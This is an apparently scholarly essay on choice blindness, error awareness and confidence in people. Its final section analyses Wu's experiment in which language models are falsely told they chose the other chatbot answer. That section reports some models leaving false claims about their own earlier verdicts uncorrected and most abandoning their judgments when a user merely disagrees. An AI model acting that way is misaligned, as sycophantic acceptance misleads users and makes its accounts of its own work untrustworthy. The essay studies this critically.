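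Two features of the design probably kept that number low. The rejected answer appeared without its "A" or "B" label or the other answer beside it, so participants had to recognise it from memory after reading two unfamiliar texts once. They also had no button for reporting an error, and Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote in the justification that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected. The language models that coded the justifications had instructions to count a complaint about the answer's quality as a failure to detect, so a participant who recognised the rejected answer and wrote only that it was poor would have counted as deceived.

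Wu then had language models judge which of the two answers each justification was about, and checked the results by hand. Forty-two justifications, or 21%, drew on the answer that had been swapped in, and 71 were too vague to tell. But 69, or 34.5%, matched the answer the participant had originally picked. One person praised an answer for giving more detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the original but not of the text on the screen.

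Wu interprets these 69 cases as implicit memory. They could equally include people who knew which answer they had picked and justified it without mentioning the swap. Some may be accidental matches, since both answers respond to the same question and a vague remark about one can fit the other. Wu coded only the swapped trials this way, so there is no baseline rate of accidental matches from unswapped trials. The final questionnaire gives clearer evidence that some people noticed swaps without saying so, because nine people who had raised no objection later described the swaps in it.

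Wu remarks that it doesn't matter to companies that train chatbots on such ratings whether people miss a swap or notice it but say nothing, because the label is wrong either way. But this distinction matters more than anything else in the data for judging whether people monitor their choices.

### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

Covert detection means noticing a swapped choice without saying so. Grassi and colleagues designed two computer experiments to look for it. In the first, 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs and picked the one they thought had scored higher for beauty in a photography competition. On eight of the 30 trials, the computer displayed the rejected photograph as the chosen one. The photograph stayed on the screen for five seconds while an eye tracker measured the participant's pupil, which widens with arousal and surprise. The participant then explained the choice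 aloud. Nobody had told participants to expect or report errors. After the experiment, the researchers revealed that they had swapped some photographs and asked everyone to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30. The second experiment repeated this with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, to bring it closer to the card trick.

The first swap is the fairest to compare with earlier studies, because participants who catch one swap start looking for more. In the first experiment, 10 of the 41 participants (24%) objected to the first swap at the time, and 31 of the 41 (76%) marked it as swapped on the sheet. Over all eight swaps, participants reported 56% at the time and later identified 84%. They wrongly marked only 3% of the untouched pairs, so they weren't marking pairs at random.

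Ten participants objected to nothing during the session, yet they did as well on the sheet as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight admitted to making up reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. The researchers describe one participant who reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then calmly explained why they had chosen it. Such cases undermine a common argument for choice blindness, that people must have been fooled because they gave reasons so readily. By the definition used here, those eight weren't confabulating, since their explanations weren't sincere. Participants who reported some swaps and not others mostly said they had suspected a wrong key press or a fault in the experiment.

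Across both experiments, Grassi and colleagues judge that 135 of the 206 unreported swaps, about 65%, were covert detections. People later identified 115 of 138 unreported swaps (83%) in the first experiment, but only 20 of 68 (29%) in the second. The photographs in the first experiment showed varied scenes and were much easier to remember than those in the second, which showed 30 pairs of unfamiliar women's faces with neutral expressions.

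The pupil measurements support the same conclusion, but less clearly than the paper's summary suggests. Pupils were wider on swapped trials than on untouched ones, whether or not the participant objected. From pupil size alone, the researchers could tell swapped trials from untouched ones with 65% accuracy in the first experiment and 61% in the second, but they couldn't tell which swaps a participant would report. There would be stronger evidence that pupil size tracks noticing if pupils also stayed small when people truly missed a swap. The first experiment had only 16 usable trials, from 11 people, in which the participant neither reported the swap nor marked it later. Pupils were slightly wider on these than on untouched trials, but the difference could easily be chance.

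In the second experiment, pupils did widen on swaps that people neither reported nor identified afterwards. Participants may have noticed these swaps and forgotten them by the end, which is plausible with so many similar faces, or their bodies may have reacted to something they never became aware of. In an earlier study, Pärnamets and colleagues found a similar widening on unreported swaps and attributed it to mental effort without awareness. The picture on a swapped trial is also always one the participant has just rejected, and people's pupils might respond differently to a picture they like less. The pupil data alone show that participants responded differently to swapped and untouched trials, but not that they knew why.

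The sheet of pairs has its own weakness, because people filled it in after learning about the swaps and could work out which pairs had been swapped. Someone who had noticed nothing might look at a pair, prefer the waterfall, remember explaining why they had picked the bridge, and conclude that the pair had been swapped. The low false-alarm rate doesn't rule this out, because on unswapped pairs people's current preference usually matches the explanation they remember giving.

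Some evidence goes against this reconstruction. People's confidence in a choice made little difference to whether they later identified the swap, although it clearly affected whether they objected at the time. Reconstruction should work badly for close choices, because people's present preference is then a poor guide to their past one. The results are consistent with people noticing swaps of close choices too, but not thinking them worth mentioning.

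### Doubting one's own memory

Participants may miss a swap, notice it and conceal that they did, or suspect it without being sure. On the sixth swap, one participant in Grassi and colleagues' study told the experimenter that they had sometimes thought earlier that they'd chosen the other picture, but hadn't been certain. Their memory was correct each time, but at first they gave more weight to the computer's evidence.

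Deferring to the computer can be perfectly reasonable. Suppose Maria remembers picking A, and that her memory for such choices is right 90% of the time. The screen says she picked B. If she thinks that the computer displays the wrong picture once in a hundred trials, the probability that it has done so now is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.08

so she should conclude that she misremembers. If she thinks the computer goes wrong on one trial in five, the same calculation gives 0.69, and she should object. Her memory is equally good in both cases. With the card trick the first number would be smaller still, because cards don't usually turn into other cards on their way across a table.

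Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested this idea by making the experimenter look unreliable. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer and then justified each choice by clicking a button such as "eyes" or "nose". One button read "I chose the other card". After the eighth trial, two of the three groups saw a fake Windows error message and went to get help. An actor playing a researcher then fixed the problem, confidently for one group and while admitting he lacked the skills for the other. The third group saw no error.

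Before the interruption, the groups had noticed between 11% and 15% of swaps. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher clicked the button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of the group without an error. By the last swap, the groups no longer differed reliably. All three groups clicked the button on fewer than 5% of untouched trials, so the students who distrusted the researcher hadn't begun to reject everything. In two further experiments, people also reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. One experiment used an accomplice in the waiting room, and the other used a welcome message that made the experimenter sound more or less competent.

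The swap was equally visible to all three groups, so an easier task can't explain the rise to 44%. The interruption may have led some students to trust their own memory over the computer, and others to say what they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Because it came before students made the choice that the computer then swapped, it may also have led them to look at the faces more carefully and remember them better.

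Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, got an even larger effect. They repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped the participant describe how they had made the choice. People then detected the swap in 80% of cases, compared with 33% without the interview, according to Marchant and colleagues. Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it through particular mental acts. A more cautious reading is that during the interview people thought about their choice for longer, which would strengthen their memory of it, and saw that someone took it seriously. Either way, people had access to far more of their choice than their behaviour in the ordinary experiment suggested.

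Politeness towards the experimenter is probably only part of the explanation. Marchant and colleagues note that people who score high on compliance or on the wish to make a good impression have not consistently missed more swaps than others. *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) compared 16 autistic adults with 21 non-autistic adults, on the assumption that social demands affect autistic people less. Wu cites it as evidence that social demands don't explain the effect, though a study that small could miss a moderate difference. Most of the silent participants in Grassi and colleagues' first experiment said they kept quiet because they took the swaps for part of the task, which has little to do with politeness.

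### What gives a swap away

Taya and colleagues list three ways people might notice a swap. Participants may compare the displayed face with the one they remember picking. They may remember a detail that decided their choice, such as the shape of a smile, and find it missing. Or they may dislike something about the displayed face, such as the jewellery, so much that they can't believe they chose that face. This last method needs no memory of the choice, because participants are working the choice out again.

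In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people objected more often when they had been confident in their choice. This fits both memory and reconstruction, because a strong preference leaves a clearer memory and is also easier to work out again. Confidence was barely linked to later identification, which is better evidence for memory. But in the experiment with faces, people identified fewer swaps when the two faces were similarly attractive, so their ability to tell the pictures apart also mattered.

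People may also remember what they did with their hands. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) arranged for people to receive the face they wanted through an incorrect action. People rejected it with very high confidence, and their later preferences changed as well. This is the reverse of choice blindness, because they turned down the outcome they had intended. A person who protests "I didn't choose that" may therefore be remembering which way they moved, not which face they preferred. That memory still comes from the original act, and an outsider who hadn't watched couldn't have used it.

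### How much of it is silence

Studies that questioned participants afterwards allow a rough estimate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, tested 60 students on sad and neutral faces and found that later questioning added very little. The table compares their results with those of the other two groups. The third column gives the share of initially unreported swaps that participants later identified.

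| Study and material | Reported at once | Identified only later | Who looked through the pictures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, sad faces | 16% | 3% | People who said that something had been strange |
| Wang and colleagues, neutral faces | 28% | 9% | People who said that something had been strange |
| Johansson and colleagues, faces, card trick | 13% | At most 15% | People who said, after hearing about the swaps, that they had noticed |
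| Grassi and colleagues, faces | 60% | 29% | Everyone |
| Grassi and colleagues, colour photographs | 56% | 83% | Everyone |

The bottom two rows have the highest rates of later identification, and they come from the only experiments in which every participant went through every pair. A person who assumed the swaps were part of the experiment might well tell an interviewer that nothing strange had happened, and in Wang and colleagues' procedure that person never saw the pictures again. Some of the low rates at the top must reflect this. But it can't explain the difference between faces and photographs in Grassi and colleagues' work, since both groups filled in the same kind of sheet.

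Forgetting accounts for part of that difference. In the experiment with faces, people later identified only 53% of the swaps that they had reported aloud, and these they had certainly noticed. The sheet must have missed many silent detections as well. Suppose that people remember silently noticed swaps as often as reported ones, and mark unnoticed swaps as often as they mark untouched pairs, which was 9% of the time. If s is the share of unreported swaps that people had noticed, then

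0.53s + 0.09(1 − s) = 0.29

which gives s ≈ 0.45. The same calculation for the colour photographs, where people later identified 86.5% of the swaps they had reported, gives about 0.96. With only 68 unreported swaps behind it, the figure for faces could be wrong by twenty points or more in either direction. It would be too low if saying "that's not my choice" aloud helps people to remember the swap, and too high if they reconstructed some swaps from the sheet.

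When people choose between distinctive pictures on a computer, nearly all apparent choice blindness comes from people who notice the swap but don't mention it. With unfamiliar faces, staying silent and missing the swap seem to contribute about equally. The card trick is harder to judge. Its faces are as forgettable as those in Grassi and colleagues' second experiment, and the evidence for the false choice is much stronger, so the share of people who missed the swap or trusted the card over their memory was probably larger than in that experiment. Participants said nothing about 87% of the swaps, which is an upper limit on how often they had lost track of their choice. Finding the true figure would require repeating the card trick and then going through every pair with every participant.

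## How people detect their own errors and judge what they did

Swapping a person's choice sets their memory against an outside record. Psychologists study what people know about their own actions without such a record by using quick, simple tasks in which everyone sometimes presses a wrong key. These errors are easier to interpret than a pupil that widens at a swapped photograph, because the person really did make a mistake and nothing unexpected appeared on the screen.

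### Corrections that come too fast

Rabbitt (1966) timed people in tasks where each signal called for one of four or one of ten responses. When they pressed a wrong key and then corrected it, the correction came 100 to 150 milliseconds sooner than the same key press made as an ordinary correct answer. If they had started again from the signal, the correction should have taken at least the usual time. They must therefore have already worked out part of the right answer when they pressed the wrong key.

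In a later experiment, Rabbitt compared two ways of responding to an error. People either pressed the key they should have pressed, or pressed a single key that meant "error". They were faster and more accurate with the right key than with the error key, although nothing in the task told them that they had made a mistake. Rabbitt inferred that people correct errors because they know which response they should have made. They don't have to notice the error first, because they may have finished choosing the right response only after making the wrong one.

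Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, collected nearly 15,000 errors from 145 people who typed single words from dictation, and found that they repaired some of these errors without knowing it. A correction is therefore weak evidence that someone knows what they did, and researchers usually ask people as well. When asked, people report noticing most of their slips. *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study* used a task in which participants sometimes had to hold back a key press. Participants were aware of 86% of the presses they should have withheld, but the figure for individuals ranged from 22% to 99%.

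### Two brain signals after an error

Electrodes on the scalp pick up two responses to a wrong key press. The error-related negativity is a dip in voltage that peaks about 50 milliseconds after the press and comes from the middle of the frontal cortex. The error positivity follows between 200 and 500 milliseconds after the press, further back on the head.

In an influential experiment by Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, the early negativity was just as large after errors that people missed as after errors they reported. This suggested that the brain can register an error without the person becoming aware of it. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* describes this view as the dogma of the following decade and questions it. *Error awareness and the insula* lists later studies in which the negativity was smaller when people were less likely to notice the error.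 The error positivity is more consistently linked to awareness, with most studies finding that it is larger after errors that people report.

Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, separated the two signals with a task in which participants saw a row of seven letters and pressed one of three keys according to the middle letter. The other six letters were identical to each other and always belonged to a different key, so pressing that key was always an error, and participants knew this. On a third of trials, a meaningless pattern replaced the middle letter from the start. Participants then could not know the right answer, but if they pressed the key for the surrounding letters, they could still work out that they had made an error. After each press, they answered "correct", "error" or "don't know".

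When the middle letter was visible, participants reported 85% of their errors and called only 0.5% of their correct answers errors. When there was no middle letter, they still reported 82% of the errors they could have known about. After pressing either of the other two keys, when they could only have guessed, they said "don't know" 93% of the time. The errors they reported on trials without a middle letter produced an error positivity but no measurable error-related negativity.

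These participants recognized their errors because they knew the rule and which key they had just pressed. Anyone who knew the rule and watched their fingers could have reached the same conclusion. But the screen went black after each press, so the participants had to feel or remember what their hand had done.

The results come from 21 of the 33 people tested. The other 12 reported fewer than 40% of the detectable errors on trials without a middle letter, so this inference is not automatic. The absence of the early signal is also less clear-cut than the title suggests. This negativity was also small when the middle letter was visible only briefly, and the difference from trials without a middle letter could have been due to chance. However, evidence from brain damage is consistent with Dumsky and colleagues' conclusion. *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling following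 rostral anterior cingulate* reports that patients with damage to part of the frontal cortex could still signal their errors although their rapid monitoring was impaired.

Two further studies suggest that the brain's response to errors is more than a reflex tied to one task. In *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence*, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish errors from correct answers in a visual task, using the brain activity that followed each answer. The classifier also worked when people compared the pitch of two sounds, and it predicted their reported confidence. *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* describes a signal, very similar to the error positivity, that predicted whether people would ask to see the evidence again before making a final decision.

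### Scoring confidence

Reporting an error is a yes-or-no judgment, but people can also rate how sure they are that they were right. To score these ratings, researchers have to separate how good people are at the task from how well they know when they are right. An easy task makes confidence look accurate even if the person isn't especially good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

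Suppose people have to say whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Sensitivity to the task is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of rightward trials on which the person answers "right", and F is the share of leftward trials on which they wrongly answer "right". The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who answers "right" on 84% of rightward trials and 16% of leftward ones has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

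Maniscalco and Lau devised a matching score for confidence, called meta-d′. It is the d′ at which an ideal judge, who bases confidence on exactly the evidence behind the choice, would produce a person's confidence ratings. Three hypothetical people with a d′ of 2 all feel highly confident after 59% of their correct answers and differ only in how often they feel highly confident after an error.

| Person | High confidence after errors | meta-d′ | meta-d′ / d′ |
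|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14% | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 36% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 3% | 3 | 1.5 |

The theory predicts Ana's figures for an ideal judge who feels sure whenever the evidence lies more than one standard deviation from the dividing line between left and right. Evidence this strong favours the correct side on 50% of all trials and the wrong side on 2.3%. She is right on 84% of trials and wrong on 16%, so she feels sure after 0.50/0.84 = 59% of her correct answers and 0.023/0.16 = 14% of her errors. Ben has the same evidence, but his confidence ratings fail to reflect much of it. *Skill and self-knowledge* uses the term "metacognitive efficiency" for what the ratio measures, which is how well people turn the available information into confidence judgments.

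Cleo is unusual because she knows more about whether she was right than her choices can account for. Maniscalco and Lau suggested that ratios above 1, like hers, might be measurement artefacts. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, reply that such ratios occur routinely and are to be expected if confidence can draw on information that the choice did not use. That information might still be about the dots rather than about how Cleo decided. If she saw the dots for a moment longer after answering, her ratio would rise without her gaining any insight into her decision.

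### Why one stream of evidence isn't enough

Fleming and Daw compare three models of where confidence comes from. In each, dots drift left (d = −1) or right (d = 1), and the brain receives a noisy sample of evidence, X_act. The person answers "right" if X_act is above zero and "left" otherwise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

In the first-order model, confidence uses the same sample as the choice. The probability that the dots drift right is then

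P(right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2X_act))

A sample of 0.05 leads the person to answer "right" with 52% confidence. Confidence can never fall below 50%, because a sample that favoured "left" would have produced the answer "left". People who worked this way could feel unsure but never believe they had just made a mistake.

In the second model, which Fleming and Daw call postdecisional, more evidence arrives after the answer. If the next sample is −1, the person adds it to the 0.05, and confidence in "right" drops to 13%. This allows people to change their minds, but Fleming and Daw note that waiting for new evidence may be too slow to explain the quickest error detection.

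The second-order model has two samples from the start. X_act drives the choice, and a separate but related sample, X_conf, feeds the judgment about it. The judging part cannot see X_act. It does know X_conf, the action a, and roughly how the two samples go together, and from these it works out

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(X_conf | d) × P(a | X_conf, d)

Suppose the noise in the two samples has a correlation of 0.5, and someone answers "right" while X_conf is −1. Based on X_conf alone, the chance that the dots drift right is 12%. The answer is also evidence, because something in the person favoured "right", and it raises the chance to 35%. That is still below half, so the person can know at once that they have probably made an error. If X_conf is zero, which favours neither direction, the answer alone raises confidence from 50% to 72%.

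Fleming and Daw point out that a person would use this same calculation to judge somebody else's answer. If the two samples become identical, the model turns into the first-order one and can no longer detect errors. In this model, perfect access to the evidence behind a choice would therefore make people worse at catching their own mistakes, because they would have no independent information to check the choice against.

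As evidence gets stronger, people usually become more confident when they are right and less confident when they are wrong. All three models predict this pattern, so it can't distinguish between them. Only the second-order model predicts that acting will change confidence. In an anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, people judged their accuracy better when they rated their confidence after deciding than when they rated it before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two experiments in which information about their own response also improved people's confidence judgments. Fleming and colleagues used magnetic pulses to stimulate the premotor cortex, a brain area that prepares movements. Pulses that conflicted with the person's response lowered confidence in correct answers, and pulses that matched it raised confidence, while accuracy stayed the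 same. So people seem to use internal information about what they did as a clue to whether they were right.

### When the fingers and the screen disagree

Usually the internal information and the visible result agree, so nobody can tell which one a person relies on. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump separated them in 2010. They had skilled typists type words on a computer that secretly corrected some of their errors and inserted errors into some correctly typed words. They then compared what the typists said about their accuracy with how fast they typed afterwards. People tend to slow down after an error, as Rabbitt had already found for the first correct response after a correction. The table sets out the results, as summarised in *Typing Style and the Use of Different Sources of Information during Typing*.

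| What the fingers did | What the screen showed | What typists tended to report | Slower typing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed correctly | Correct word | Correct | No |
| Made an error | Error | Error | Yes |
| Typed correctly | Inserted error | Error | No |
| Made an error | Corrected word | Correct | Yes |

In the last two rows, typists' reports depended on what the screen showed, while their typing speed depended on what they had actually typed. They took the blame for errors they hadn't made and the credit for words they had mistyped. Logan and Crump explain this with an outer control loop that handles words and checks the screen, and an inner loop that handles keystrokes. Typists seem to be partly aware that they rely on the screen, since in questionnaires they name it as the source they use most often to detect errors.

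The slowing means that the typists' nervous systems must have retained some difference between right and wrong keystrokes. It doesn't prove that anything in the typists represented an error as an error, because a finger in the wrong place could also delay the next keystroke. The retained difference did not determine what the typists said, so an experimenter who had listened only to their answers would have concluded that they relied only on the record and retained nothing else about their keystrokes.

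### When people hear themselves say another word

A speaker's record of what they said is the sound of their own voice. Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) falsified this record in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, some years before researchers began replacing words in the output of language models. They analysed data from 78 Swedish speakers who took a Stroop test, in which people see colour words such as "green" printed in another colour and name the colour of the print. Participants wore a soundproofed headset that played their voice back somewhat louder than normal. Four times in 250 words, the software blocked the word they were saying and played an earlier recording of them saying another. Someone who said "grå" (grey) heard the similar-sounding "grön" (green), or the reverse. The screen then asked, "What did you say?"

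The researchers counted any suspicion as detection, even if participants mentioned it only after learning about the trick. When the false word started within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the real one, participants detected 32% of the swaps, and hardly anyone had more than a vague hunch. When the timing was worse, they detected 56%.

Participants missed 91 swaps. On 35 of these, they answered the question with the word they had heard. On another 15, they corrected themselves unprompted, with remarks such as "I mean grey". On 27, they gave the word they had actually said, but later explained in an interview that they had been correcting a mistake. The remaining 14 were unclear. Lind and colleagues conclude that participants accepted the false word as their own in 85% of the swaps they missed.

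In the 27 cases, participants said "grey", heard "green", and answered "grey", which accurately reported what they had said. But according to the interviews, they believed they had said "green" and were supplying the correct colour. They had worked the answer out again, which only the interviews revealed. This interpretation also depends on participants remembering, minutes later, what they had meant. Without these cases, participants clearly accepted the false word at the time in 50 of 91 cases, or 55%.

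Researchers dispute how often people noticed the swaps. Lind and colleagues excluded all swaps after a participant's first detection, reasoning that the participant was by then looking for tricks. Critics included those trials and calculated a detection rate of 73%. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* repeats this figure and adds that the demands of the Stroop test may have weakened people's monitoring. In their reply, *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2015) defend the exclusions and report that participants detected 38% of the swaps when only each person's first swap is counted. This is the best figure for unsuspecting speakers because it leaves out the alerted trials that inflate the 73% and gives no extra weight to people who kept missing swaps. Half of these first swaps were mistimed, so the rate might have been even lower with better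 timing.

In *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring*, Lind and colleagues propose that speakers often begin with only a rough idea of what they mean and learn the rest by listening to themselves. Their experiment supports the more modest claim that people weigh what they hear along with other evidence of what they said. The participants could feel their mouths move, hear their voices through the bones of the skull, and remember the colour on the screen. But they also knew that saying the printed word is the typical mistake in this test and that headphones don't normally change what one says, so it was reasonable to believe what they heard through the headphones. Lind and colleagues expect that people would reject a word that made no sense, such as "mat" from someone naming a picture of a cat.

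People may feel that they did something without using metacognition. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* examined people's ratings of their control over an outcome. The ratings depended on how long the outcome took to appear and how noisy the sensory signal was, but the study concludes that people could make them without assessing how reliable their own perception was. Lind's participants may likewise have accepted "green" as their own word because the timing was good and the voice was familiar.

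### Remembering which option was one's own

Minutes or weeks after a decision, the fast signals are gone and people have to rely on memory. *Reality Monitoring and Feedback Control of Speech Production Are Related Through Self-Agency* (Subramaniam, Kothare and colleagues, 2018) connects the two situations by linking reality monitoring to how speakers respond to changes in the sound of their own voice. Reality monitoring is the ability to distinguish information one generated oneself from information that came from outside.

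The psychologist Marcia Johnson developed the main account of source monitoring, the process by which people judge where a memory came from. On her account, people infer a memory's origin from its qualities, because the memory carries no label stating it. Memories of things they saw or heard tend to have more sensory detail and a clearer sense of place, while memories of things they only thought about tend to contain more traces of the thinking. Someone who wonders whether they locked the door or only meant to may recall the cold key in their hand and conclude that they locked it. People also check whether a memory is plausible, so they may attribute a memory of an impossible event to a dream.

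If Maria remembers going back and forth between two menus and feeling relieved when she settled on A, she has traces of her decision that an outsider wouldn't have, but she still has to interpret them. She might remember menu B vividly because she chose it, or because she looked at it longer before turning it down.

People's beliefs about which option they chose affect how they remember the options. In choice-supportive memory, people credit the option they chose with good features it didn't have and attribute bad features to the one they rejected. Linda Henkel and Mara Mather tested whether this effect depends on the real choice or on what people believe they chose. Participants made several imaginary choices, for example between two used cars. A week later, the researchers told them which option they had picked, sometimes incorrectly. The participants then went through a list of good and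 bad features, some of them new, and said whether each had belonged to the chosen option, the rejected one or neither. Their memories favoured the option the researchers said they had chosen.

In other studies, the bias was absent when chance had assigned the option, but appeared when someone else had chosen it in the person's best interest. This suggests that people reason from the assumption that somebody picked the option for its merits. Such reasoning seems sensible under Fleming and Daw's model. A person who no longer has the evidence behind a choice can treat the choice as a sign that the option was good, just as the person watching the dots treats their own key press as a sign of which way they were moving.

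A false reminder therefore distorts more than people's memory of which car they chose. Henkel and Mather's participants had read many of the listed features a week earlier, so they had real memories to draw on, but they decided which car those features belonged to partly by trusting what the researchers had just told them.

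## Models told they chose the other option

Henkel and Mather's participants had only a week-old memory to check a false reminder against. A chat model usually still has the exact text of its answer in its context when it receives a false claim about that answer. An experimenter can leave the whole answer there, cut it down to a letter, or have the model choose without ever writing its choice down. The less text remains, the harder it is to explain a correct objection as the model rereading its answer.

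### With the whole answer in view

Wu gave fifteen language models 200 pairs of chatbot answers and asked which answer in each pair was better and why. The models came from eight developers and included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which human annotators had marked the answer they preferred.

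Each model's reply, with its letter and its reasons, stayed in the conversation, and Wu followed up in one of three ways. In the misattribution condition, Wu told a model that had picked B, "Great, so you preferred Response A," and calmly asked it to explain what made A stronger. In the pressure condition, Wu named the model's real choice but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The control condition used the calm wording with the right letter, which shows how often a model changes its verdict just because someone asks again.

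Nine of the fifteen models accepted at most 1.5% of the false claims. The other six accepted between 4.1% and 33%. In a pilot with 100 pairs, DeepSeek-V3 objected 99 times, so its reversal over the "unhelpful and repetitive" answer was an exception.

Wu attributes the near-perfect scores to pattern matching, which seems fair. The model's earlier turn contains its choice of B and the user's message contains "Response A", so anyone who reads both can see the conflict. Wu didn't test whether a second model, given the same conversations, would catch the false claims equally well, but there is little reason to doubt it would. The six weaker models are more puzzling, because they had both pieces of text and still failed to catch some false claims.

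These scores don't show that models monitor their choices better than people do, even though Wu's human participants reported 9% of swaps. The participants had to rely on memory, while the models had both answers, their own verdict and their reasons, and could check the letter named in the false claim. A fair comparison would either let people scroll up to their own written verdict or take the models' verdict away.

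### Going along with the user

A model might accept a false claim because it fails to connect the claim with its earlier verdict, which would be a failure of monitoring. Or it might detect the conflict but give the answer the user seems to want, which is compliance. People do something similar when they notice a swap and say nothing.

In the pressure condition, thirteen models gave way at a median rate of 91.4%. (Wu left out DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B because a coding error had mixed pressure with a false attribution in their runs.) Many models that corrected the user when the user calmly misstated their choice abandoned the same choice as soon as the user disagreed with it. Wu concludes that they were complying and had not lost access to what they chose. That must be right for this condition, since the user's message reminded them of their choice.

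But "accepting" means something different in each condition. A model under pressure accepts by switching its verdict, and it can do so while knowing what it said before. "You're right, A is better" contains no error about the past. A model that receives a calm misattribution accepts by leaving a false statement about its earlier choice uncorrected. The 91.4% therefore shows that many models will correct a user about what they wrote but won't defend their verdicts. It is not a rate of failed monitoring under harder conditions.

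*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models switched to a suggested answer more often when their original answer had been wrong, and that reasoning before they answered protected correct answers more than incorrect ones. Some of the switching therefore depends on how well the original answer holds up, rather than on deference alone. A user's disagreement may push a model towards an answer it already partly favoured.

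The wording of Wu's misattribution also encourages compliance. Wu asks the model to elaborate on the strengths of A rather than to say which option it chose, and a cooperative assistant can argue for A without taking a position on who chose what. Wu used GPT-4o-mini to sort the replies into detected, accepted and ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted them again and agreed in 95.8% of cases, so the labels are fairly consistent, but they don't distinguish a model that missed the conflict from one that noticed it and didn't mention it.

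DeepSeek-V3's reversal fits a third possibility, that the model treated the message as a request to judge the pair again, with a strong hint about the expected result. Its second reply opened with "Choice: A", in the same format as its first.

To help separate these cases, the experimenter could ask a model that has accepted the false claim, "Which letter did you give in your first reply?" A model that answers "B" had the information and went along with the user, while one that answers "A" has adopted the false account, at least in what it reports. This question is the counterpart of the sheet on which Grassi and colleagues' participants marked swapped pictures. It is easier to use with a model because the experimenter can copy the conversation and ask the question before the false claim in one copy and after it in the other, so that neither question affects the other. Without such a check,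 Wu's acceptance rates may overstate how often the models had lost track of their choice.

### When only the letter remains

Wu also ran a version in which the model first replied with only the letter of its choice, without giving reasons, and then received the false claim as before. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six models rejected nearly every false claim with or without written reasons. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of false claims to accepting 51.7%. Wu writes in the abstract that blindness rose "from near-zero to over 50%", but this describes DeepSeek-R1, not the group as a whole.

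Wu concludes from this that detection relies on "shallow text matching rather than genuine self-monitoring". Nothing in the experiment requires self-monitoring, so that part of the conclusion is safe enough, but the claim about shallow text matching fits the results badly. The letter was still in the conversation, and comparing a "B" with "Response A" is about as shallow as text matching can get. A model that relied on this comparison should have done just as well after the reasons were removed. The six steady models did, but DeepSeek-R1 didn't, so something other than the letter must have helped it reject false claims when its full answer was there.

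The written reasons could have helped partly because a paragraph is harder to overlook than a single letter. A model that has just described A as repetitive would also have to contradict its own argument to praise A, which a model that wrote only "B" would not. Wu's change may have affected the choices themselves too, because the models wrote a new first reply instead of having the reasons deleted from a finished one. DeepSeek-R1 normally reasons at length before it replies, but Wu removed this reasoning from the conversation, so the letter-only version contained none of the grounds for its choice.

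DeepSeek-R1 might then have worked the choice out again. Suppose it had ignored the letter, judged each pair afresh, and objected whenever its new verdict went against the claim. Its acceptance rate would equal the share of pairs on which its verdict had flipped. A rate of 51.7% would mean that its verdicts were no more stable than coin tosses, which is hard to believe. If it had ignored the letter and simply done as the user asked, it would have accepted nearly everything. A mixture fits more easily. If its new verdict flipped on 20% of the pairs, and it went along with the user on 40% of the rest, it would accept

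0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52

of the false claims. I.e. a rate near one half needn't come from guessing, and other mixtures would give the same figure.

Wu suggests that the steady models reread the two original answers, while the others only matched text. But the steady models could equally have read the letter that recorded their choice. To test which they did, an experimenter would have to blank the letter and keep both answers. A model that had relied on the letter would then have no basis for objecting, while a model that judged the answers again would still object whenever it preferred the one it had picked.

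Wu's finding that models accept false claims more often when their original preference was weak needs a similar correction. Wu counted a preference as "strong" if it matched the human annotator's label in the dataset and "weak" if it didn't, without measuring how strongly the model preferred its choice. Those labels are a poor guide to strength, because a model can disagree with an annotator and still be quite certain. People often disagree with the annotators too. Wu's own participants agreed with the labels only 56.1% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators about 63% of the time.

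On a "weak" pair, the false claim is that the model chose the answer the annotator preferred, which is probably the better answer more often than not. So the models accepted a false claim more readily when it attributed a better choice to them. This still suggests that their present opinion of the two answers affects which false claims they accept. Testing whether they are more easily misled about close choices would require the models' scores for each letter or many repeated answers to the same pair.

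The experiment suggests that most of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, check a user's calm claim against what they have written. A few often fail to, and some check better when they have also written out their reasons.

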